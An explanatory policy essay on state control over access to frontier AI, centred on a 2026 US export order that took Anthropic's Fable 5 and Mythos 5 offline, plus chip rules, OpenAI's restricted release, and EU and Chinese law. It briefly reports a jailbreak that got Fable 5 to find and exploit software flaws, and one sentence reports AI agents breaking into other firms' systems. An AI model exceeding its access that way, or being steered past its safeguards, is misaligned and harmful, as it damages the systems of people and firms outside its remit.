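# Should governments alone decide who gets advanced AI?

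## What does it mean for a government to control who gets advanced AI?

A government controls access to advanced AI when it uses state power to decide who may use the most capable AI systems, when, and on what terms. Companies make most of these distribution decisions themselves when they choose which countries to sell in, set prices, and give some customers early access to a new model. A government can also make them by refusing a licence for a shipment of chips, forbidding a company to send a model abroad, ordering it to cut off some of its users, or holding back a release. In 2026 the United States used such powers on commercial models for the first time, which raised the question of whether governments alone should hold them.

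### Models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the same model can write software, translate a letter and summarise a contract. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are familiar examples. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now.

Training an AI model produces a very large file of numbers called the model weights. The developer runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights over and over until the outputs become useful. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of making a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*,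 gives the size of the top open models as around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model, though serving millions of customers at once takes far more. So very few organisations can make a frontier model, but a great many could run one if they had the weights.

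Most leading developers sell hosted access to their models rather than handing over the models themselves. The user's request travels to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Some people use a chat application, while others connect their own software to the model through an API, a channel by which one program sends requests to another. Either way, the host keeps a good deal of power. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit the number of requests, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or discontinue the model.

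With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The developer then loses all of those powers over each downloaded copy, and the new holder can retrain the model or remove its safety features without the developer knowing. Nobody can recall the copies. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy elsewhere. Open weights also let researchers inspect the model, organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of a minority language adapt the model to it.

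Sometimes a government is less concerned about the model than about its output, such as working code for a cyberattack. Export control law requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. Just Security treats output as a separate problem for export control, because an adversary can obtain dangerous text without holding the model's weights. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the case for cutting off every foreign user over a few kinds of output depends on whether the developer's filters work.

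### Where a state can intervene

Chips are the most physical part of advanced AI that a government can control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says they appeal to policymakers because officials can detect them, count them and deny them to particular buyers, and because the supply chain has only a few bottlenecks. The newest American rule dates from 16 November 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), it tightens controls on sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

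Chip controls can slow or prevent large training runs and limit how many people a foreign data centre can serve, but they cannot stop somebody from running one copy of a model on a handful of chips. Buyers also get around the controls, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists the usual routes: smuggling, chips below the controlled level, and computing power rented from a cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the controls depend on somebody being able to check who is using a chip after its sale, and for what, but provide no way to do so.

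A state can also control the weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). Such a rule can bar a company from giving the weights to a foreign firm. It doesn't restrict customers abroad who use the model over the internet, because the weights stay on the company's servers. Rozenshtein notes that the people it would restrict are the company's own foreign employees. A legal ban also doesn't prevent theft. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

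A government can act fastest by restricting hosted access. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign users of two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and switched the models off for everyone within hours. But such an order cannot stop users from switching to other models. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. This rise probably overstates the general trend, since people who use a routing service are already prepared to switch, and low prices explain some of it.

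The substitutes were also weaker, at least in July 2026, when British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, attack a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, whose safeguards the testers had disabled, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Cutting off hosted access therefore deprives both would-be attackers and defenders of a more capable model.

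A government can also influence when a model is released. In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before any other outside organisation gets it. A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Organisations chosen as trusted partners get access next, before general release. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) describes OpenAI starting with a small group of such partners at the White House's request. A delay can give defenders time to repair their software before attackers have the same tool, but it cannot stop a developer in another country from releasing something similar in the meantime.

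Governments can widen access to advanced AI as well as narrow it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, includes subsidising use and financing exports among the ways to spread AI across countries. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes a programme in which officials select groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications as one package. Officials may then give these groups priority in licence reviews and access to federal credit. This influences who gets AI cheaply and early, but it cannot force anyone to buy or stop them from choosing a rival supplier. By November 2026 the department had selected 33 groups, and The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected For US AI Exports Programme*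 reports that selection brings government support but no export contract.

### Building a model and handing it out

Control over distribution is easy to confuse with control over development, partly because chip controls do some of both. Barnett's proposal concerns development. States would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power and verify one another's compliance, while people could keep using existing models. The June order to Anthropic instead restricted distribution, cutting off users but leaving the company free to train any model.

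A person can want strong state control over which models get built without wanting it over who gets to use them. Barnett argues that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards, because containment means watching even small clusters of chips. If he is right, that is a good reason for governments to take charge of what companies build, but it has little bearing on who should choose between two hospitals that both want a model the government considers safe enough to exist. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that states currently control markets and strategic inputs, while a few private firms decide what to build and when to release it.

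A safety rule that binds everyone also differs from a choice of named recipients. If the rule is "No developer may release a model that fails this test", a developer can predict the result and complain if officials apply it unevenly. But whoever decides that "These hundred organisations may use the model" can reward friends and punish critics without breaking any rule. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) similarly distinguishes a "governance process", with published thresholds and fixed time limits, from a "reservation of discretion", which depends on relationships and often on politics. De Mooy points to encryption, where regulators published the key lengths that triggered export controls but kept their assessment methods classified. In August 2026, by her count, roughly 100 organisations had approved access to restricted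 American models, and the government had published no criteria for joining them. It still had not published the framework itself in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026).

Selection can be justified. If early access is meant to let defenders repair software first, somebody has to pick the defenders, and giving the model to everyone at once would defeat the purpose. Publishing the criteria also makes selection much closer to a rule. People still disagree about who should choose and who can object.

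### Three claims against sole control

Under sole control, governments decide who gets advanced AI, and nobody else has a formal role in the decision. People object to this on three grounds.

The domestic claim is that no government should decide who gets advanced AI without legal and political checks at home, such as published criteria, courts that hear appeals, and a legislature that can change the rules. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the underlying worry that decisions about who may use these models are moving out of open politics and into national security, where fewer people can ask about them.

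The international claim is that no single state or small group of states should make these decisions for the world. Woodward and Rogoyski provide much of the factual basis for this claim. Two countries control about ninety percent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and everyone else has access only with the permission of the producing state, which can withdraw it in days.

The plural claim is that developers, independent researchers, or the organisations that need the models should have a formal part, alongside governments, in deciding who gets advanced AI. The word "formal" matters because companies already have plenty of informal influence.

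None of these follows from the others. A country with excellent courts could still decide for the rest of the world. A treaty body of 150 governments could exclude everyone outside government, and some of its members might have no working courts. A government could also let the company that sells the model help choose the customers, which would meet the plural claim on paper but do very little for the public. Executive Order 14409 comes close to this, since developers are to "collaborate with the Federal Government" in selecting trusted partners, so on paper the American framework falls short of sole government control.

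In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, and three organisations ask for it. A bank in the company's own country wants to find the flaws in its payment system before thieves do. A hospital abroad wants to do the same for its patient records. A foreign army won't say why it wants the model. A government office approves the bank, turns down the other two and gives no reasons.

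A constitutional lawyer in the company's country may object only that the officials give no reasons. With a statute, public criteria and a right of appeal, she would be content for her government to keep deciding about both the hospital and the bank. She accepts the domestic claim and rejects the other two. Her reforms do little for the health minister in the hospital's country, because neither he nor the patients can vote those officials out. He wants his government to share in the decision, and would be happy for only governments to take part. A security researcher who has worked on hospital software may think that neither the officials nor the minister can judge which applicants need the model most. She wants researchers and hospitals to have votes on the panel, and doesn't much mind if one country runs it.

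They may also all agree that the army should not get the model, and that a government is the right body to refuse it. People can object to governments deciding alone and still want them to have a large part, even a veto. De Mooy begins her criticism by granting that security review before release is reasonable in principle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote days before the June order that government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. In the same essay, he asked for protection against political favouritism.

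Some critics object on constitutional grounds. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, told The National that people keep their First Amendment rights when they develop and use AI. Taken far enough, that argument would limit the state's power over how AI is distributed, even if the state shared the decision with many others.

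## How do governments now decide who gets advanced AI?

Until 2026, the United States mostly controlled who got advanced AI by controlling who could buy the chips. That year it also began intervening in the release of finished models. It ordered one company to cut off its foreign users, asked another to hold back a launch, and wrote an unpublished framework for reviewing new models. The European Union's and China's powers mostly concern what companies may offer inside their borders.

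### Rationing chips

In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set limits on chip purchases for nearly every country. It put countries into three groups, usually called tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Limit on AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan | No national cap |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | Roughly 50,000 chips per country up to the end of 2027, with exceptions |
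| 3 | China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

Chips differ in power, so officials set the cap in units of computing performance. A tier 2 country could import up to 790 million units. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, counts for about 15,800 units, which gives the 50,000 chips in the table. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards the cap, and a country could double its cap through a technology security agreement with Washington. A cloud company based in a tier 1 country could also get a general permit to build data centres in tier 2 countries. The company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in tier 1 and could put no more than 7 percent in any single tier 2 country.

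Under this scheme, Polish ministers could at least look up how many chips their country could buy, but they had no say in that number or in Poland's placement in tier 2.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Commerce Department said it burdened American firms and treated dozens of friendly countries as second class. After that, officials negotiated largely country by country and company by company. In November 2025, they authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. In January 2026, they began to consider sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule of 16 November 2026 tightened the controls again. This case-by-case approach gives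 officials more room to bargain but leaves buyers less sure what to expect.

### Executive Order 14409

Chip controls do little about the risks of a finished model that already runs on American servers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a new level of skill at breaking into software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials had already begun discussing vetting models before release. An early draft of an executive order would have made vetting mandatory, and a draft that Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days of access to each model.

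The order he did sign, on 2 June, is milder. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, sets the classified threshold for hacking ability, and a developer can ask whether a model still under development passes it. If it does, the developer can offer officials the 30-day preview before the two sides choose the trusted partners.

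Officials may tell a developer how its model did on the tests "as appropriate", but nobody else can work out which models qualify. In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These institutions could hardly afford to find every flaw in their own software, and an AI company choosing its first customers might well overlook them.

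The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Under a standard clause, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital that officials leave off the list cannot use it to challenge them. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, also points to gaps in the order. Trump left the term "covered frontier model" for officials to define, and a major developer could decline to take part.

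The first disclaimer applies only to that section. Elsewhere, the order preserves every power that agencies already had by law, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend software, through an Anthropic programme called Project Glasswing. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew the release date and did not object.

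Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest early account of what happened next. Two days later, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way to jailbreak the model (get it to do something its safeguards should block). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. on Friday officials gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

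The letter barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, with no exception for citizens of allied countries or Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they lost access too because the order took effect immediately and the company could not tell which users were foreign.

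Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick apparently wanted this result. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Lutnick when he realised that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, the government deliberately used a rule about foreigners to recall the models worldwide.

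Each side blames the other for the escalation. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. These accounts are compatible, since officials did spend hours asking and Anthropic did resist because it thought the jailbreak trivial. Who is more to blame depends largely on how serious the flaw was.

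Most of the public evidence suggests that it was minor. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, which is ordinary work for people who defend software. Anthropic later repeated the test on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a detail missing from Anthropic's first statement. Every other model the company tried could write such code too, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

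Anthropic was judging its own product. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was out of line with the report's contents. More than a hundred executives, security experts and academics also wrote to the administration with their concerns. A US official said that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results. Even if the jailbreak was minor, officials may have acted reasonably that Friday. One of the world's largest cloud companies had warned them about a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and checking whether such a warning is exaggerated takes time.

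Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds another possible motive. Officials worried about Chinese access to Mythos, although Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access or how. This worry would explain the focus on nationality better than a jailbreak does, since Americans can use a jailbreak just as easily as foreigners.

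The administration lifted the controls in two stages. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes to its safeguards. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, found the first version of these changes inadequate. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, but for the next few days only organisations on a list attached to his letter could use it, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

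Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained an extra filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter probably made the model somewhat safer, but also more irritating for programmers, because it blocks more of their harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research, which brought the company and the state closer.

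### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

While Fable was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. In Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, a source told CNN that both OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 to be on a par with Mythos.

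OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Accounts of how it chose them differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a staff memo obtained by The Information that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

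In the same announcement, the company argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it thought doing so was the best way to reach a general release within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release, and two days later anyone could use it. Altman told CNBC that he had had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Fortune (2026) reported. The preview had lasted 13 days, less than half of the 30 days that the executive order allows the government before trusted partners get a model.

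A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" and told Axios that companies needed no permission and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to them (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

OpenAI had a request from the White House, while Anthropic had an order from the Commerce Department. The framework for clarifying who was in charge did not yet exist. Gold describes AI companies as confused about which agency was directing policy.

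### Who controls the list?

On 17 July, CNBC reported that the White House intended to keep choosing who gets access to frontier AI models. Its story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each picked the organisations that got early access to their most powerful models. One of the two people said the companies would now need explicit government approval for each partner.

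The same report connected this to Gold Eagle, a new government programme for finding and repairing software flaws together with private companies. Executive Order 14409 had called for a clearinghouse of this kind to coordinate the search for flaws, check them, and help distribute the repairs. The order gave it no role in choosing who gets a model. But a person familiar with Gold Eagle told CNBC that it would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. If that is correct, the programme has grown well beyond its description in the order.

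A White House official again denied that the government approved AI releases, and told CNBC that all testing and meetings were voluntary.

The denial is hard to reconcile with the events of June. Lutnick's list of permitted users was a legal document, and Altman's memo describes approvals of individual customers. The broader claim about future models has weaker support, since it comes from anonymous sources. In the White House's defense, no law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, and OpenAI chose to accept the request. But it did so two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best product off the market in one evening. An administration official also told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

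The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the process is voluntary in name only. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of the administration, but its reading seems right in practice, because a company that refuses a voluntary request now knows what the next letter may contain. This does not settle whether the June letter was lawful.

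Even Sacks, who had defended the June order, has criticized the policy. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Sacks called this concerning and warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down".

### The unpublished framework

The 60-day period set by Executive Order 14409 ended on 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed to CBS News that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details of its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House met with technology companies on 4 August to discuss it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start to use it.

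The public knows about the framework through leaks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House had no plan to release the text, and that the text says it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. The headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, goes further by describing an exemption from vetting. The difference matters to anyone who publishes model weights because the review takes place before release. An exemption would keep an open-weight developer out of the review altogether, while the provision Axios describes would protect the model only after release.

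Open-weight developers were badly placed to clear this up because the White House had largely left them out of its preview of the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The companies that had read the rules were large. By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the text to be published, and the next day CBS News reported that the White House had still not released it.

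It is also unclear who qualifies as a trusted partner. Without published criteria, a regional hospital that wants early access cannot find out what it would have to prove, or whether to contact the developer or the government. If it has already been rejected, it has no published standard to compare its application with.

Conner also asks whether the framework prevents American companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. If the framework forbids such sharing, the British government, one of the few others that can test frontier models, would have to wait for general release.

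There is a decent argument for keeping part of the framework secret. If the NSA published its tests, a developer could train a model to fall just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which hacking skills most worry the US government. But an attacker would learn very little from the deadlines, the criteria for trusted partners or the name of the office that decides. The 30-day window is already public, and nobody has suggested that it helps hackers.

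### The September Accord

The administration's public message changed in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amazon, whose warning had set off the June order, did not sign.

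Each company agreed to four layers of checks, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes:

- controls that monitor a model during training and use, and prevent it from hacking or getting unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the auditors' reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

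The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standard they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. The companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to.

All four layers of the accord concern a developer's control over its own models. They address real problems, after a summer in which AI agents from several companies broke into other firms' systems. But the accord's omissions matter most to the question of who gets advanced AI. It does not cover the trusted partners, the 30-day window or the Commerce Department's power over exports, so a company could comply with all of it and still receive a letter like the one of 12 June.

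On 4 October, Trump followed up on the accord by announcing a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. By late October, its members were considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. These dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders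 will be able to see in January which companies have named an auditor, though they probably won't be able to judge the auditor's quality.

### Selling American AI abroad

During the same months, the US government was trying to get more foreigners to use American AI. In July 2025, Trump launched the AI exports programme by executive order. Under the programme, groups of companies sell AI as a package. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House added a National Champions Initiative. This would bring leading AI companies from partner countries into the American packages, so that a government could buy from the United States without shutting out its own firms.

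In December 2025, the United States also launched Pax Silica, a diplomatic grouping meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. The Standard's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* shows Japan's ambassador signing the declaration.

Promoting AI and restricting it can be compatible. A government may reasonably want to sell its allies most models while holding back the few that are best at hacking. In June, a reporter asked the State Department whether the new limits contradicted Pax Silica. A representative answered that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", as Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

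The June order made that case harder to believe, because it applied equally to an ally's hospital and an adversary's army. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that it undermined the export drive when many countries already wanted AI of their own. Foreign buyers have to consider whether they will still have access next year, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw it, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes. Less than a month after officials cut off Mythos worldwide, the controls had ended and the administration was again working with Anthropic on a plan to give the model to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

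### Europe and China

The European Union can stop a company from selling an AI model in Europe, though it cannot stop an American company from selling that model to Brazil. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If a company breaks the rules, or if the tests raise serious and well-founded concerns about a large-scale risk, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

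This power is strong on paper, and a European recall could look much like the American one to a user in Lyon. But a published law sets out the grounds for a recall, the company has a right to be heard before the Commission fines it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. The Act does not let the Commission decide which individual customers get a model first. The Commission can remove an AI system from the European market, but it cannot make a foreign company or its government supply one.

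China's government has tighter control over access at home. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must follow the state's limits on content. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. The rules do not cover companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese factory can often use a model that its workers could not get as a public chatbot.

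The Chinese authorities also influence which chips their companies buy. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, to favour domestic suppliers. An American export licence therefore does not guarantee a sale, because the buyer's government may block the purchase.

So far, China has been more relaxed about models leaving the country. Its export control list has included some AI technologies since 2020, including personalised recommendation systems, and exporters need a licence for those. Yet Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of some of their best models, such as Moonshot's Kimi series. Once the weights are public, the Chinese government has no more power than anyone else to decide who uses that version.

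China guards its AI researchers and companies closely. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, complied with Chinese rules on technology exports, even though Manus had moved from China to Singapore.

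## Does the law allow a government to decide this by itself?

American law probably lets the Commerce Department decide who may receive the weights of a frontier model. It is much less clear that the department may also decide who can use a model over the internet, and no court has ruled on the question. The order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the best test so far, because officials applied a law about transfers to models that stayed on their maker's servers.

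### The statute, the regulations and the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian goods and know-how that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through rules called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Instructions for running a chip-making machine can count as technology.

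BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items for exporters to check. It can act faster by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published a broader rule. Those letters concerned specific customers who might be helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, whereas the June letter covered every foreign national.

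In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions on top AI models were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The article is a reprint of a report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter.

He did cite two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a licence for any item within its jurisdiction if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

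The military-intelligence provision fits the order badly because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order also covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Denmark. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground. A Russian officer can easily open an account under a Danish name, as the department could point out, but if that justified a worldwide requirement, the list of countries would hardly matter.

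The emerging-technology ground has a procedural problem. ECRA requires an interagency and public notice process before officials identify an emerging technology. On 18 June, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place. He said none was required, because an "is informed" letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This may be a good defence of the letter under the military-intelligence provision, but it doesn't obviously answer the members' question, which was about a separate procedure in the statute. The word "interim" may give officials some room to act first and consult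 later, though it is unclear how much.

### Does a reply from a model release technology?

Under the EAR, an export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in Texas releases controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its own office, officials treat this as a "deemed export" to India. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. This is how an export order could reach Anthropic's foreign employees inside the United States.

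A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS has interpreted that word fairly narrowly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. A programmer who asks Fable 5 to fix a bug gets an answer, but she never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

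Whether a user has received an export depends on what counts as the export, which could be the model's weights, its reply, or the use of the model.

The weights are the easiest to fit into the law. Rozenshtein regards them as the technology itself, and handing over a file is a familiar kind of release. Mayer Brown raises a doubt even about the weights, because the regulations define technology by the item it helps somebody develop, produce or use, and Lutnick did not identify one. Officials could probably have named one, such as software for breaking into networks. But a restriction based on the weights would cover only some of Anthropic's foreign staff and none of Fable's customers.

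The control list no longer mentions weights. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era rule on weights in May 2025, but the entry for them, 4E091, stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule on chips removed the entry on 19 November 2026. A company that wants to send its weights to a laboratory in London therefore has no entry to check, but it could still get a letter, because the military-intelligence provision also covers unlisted items.

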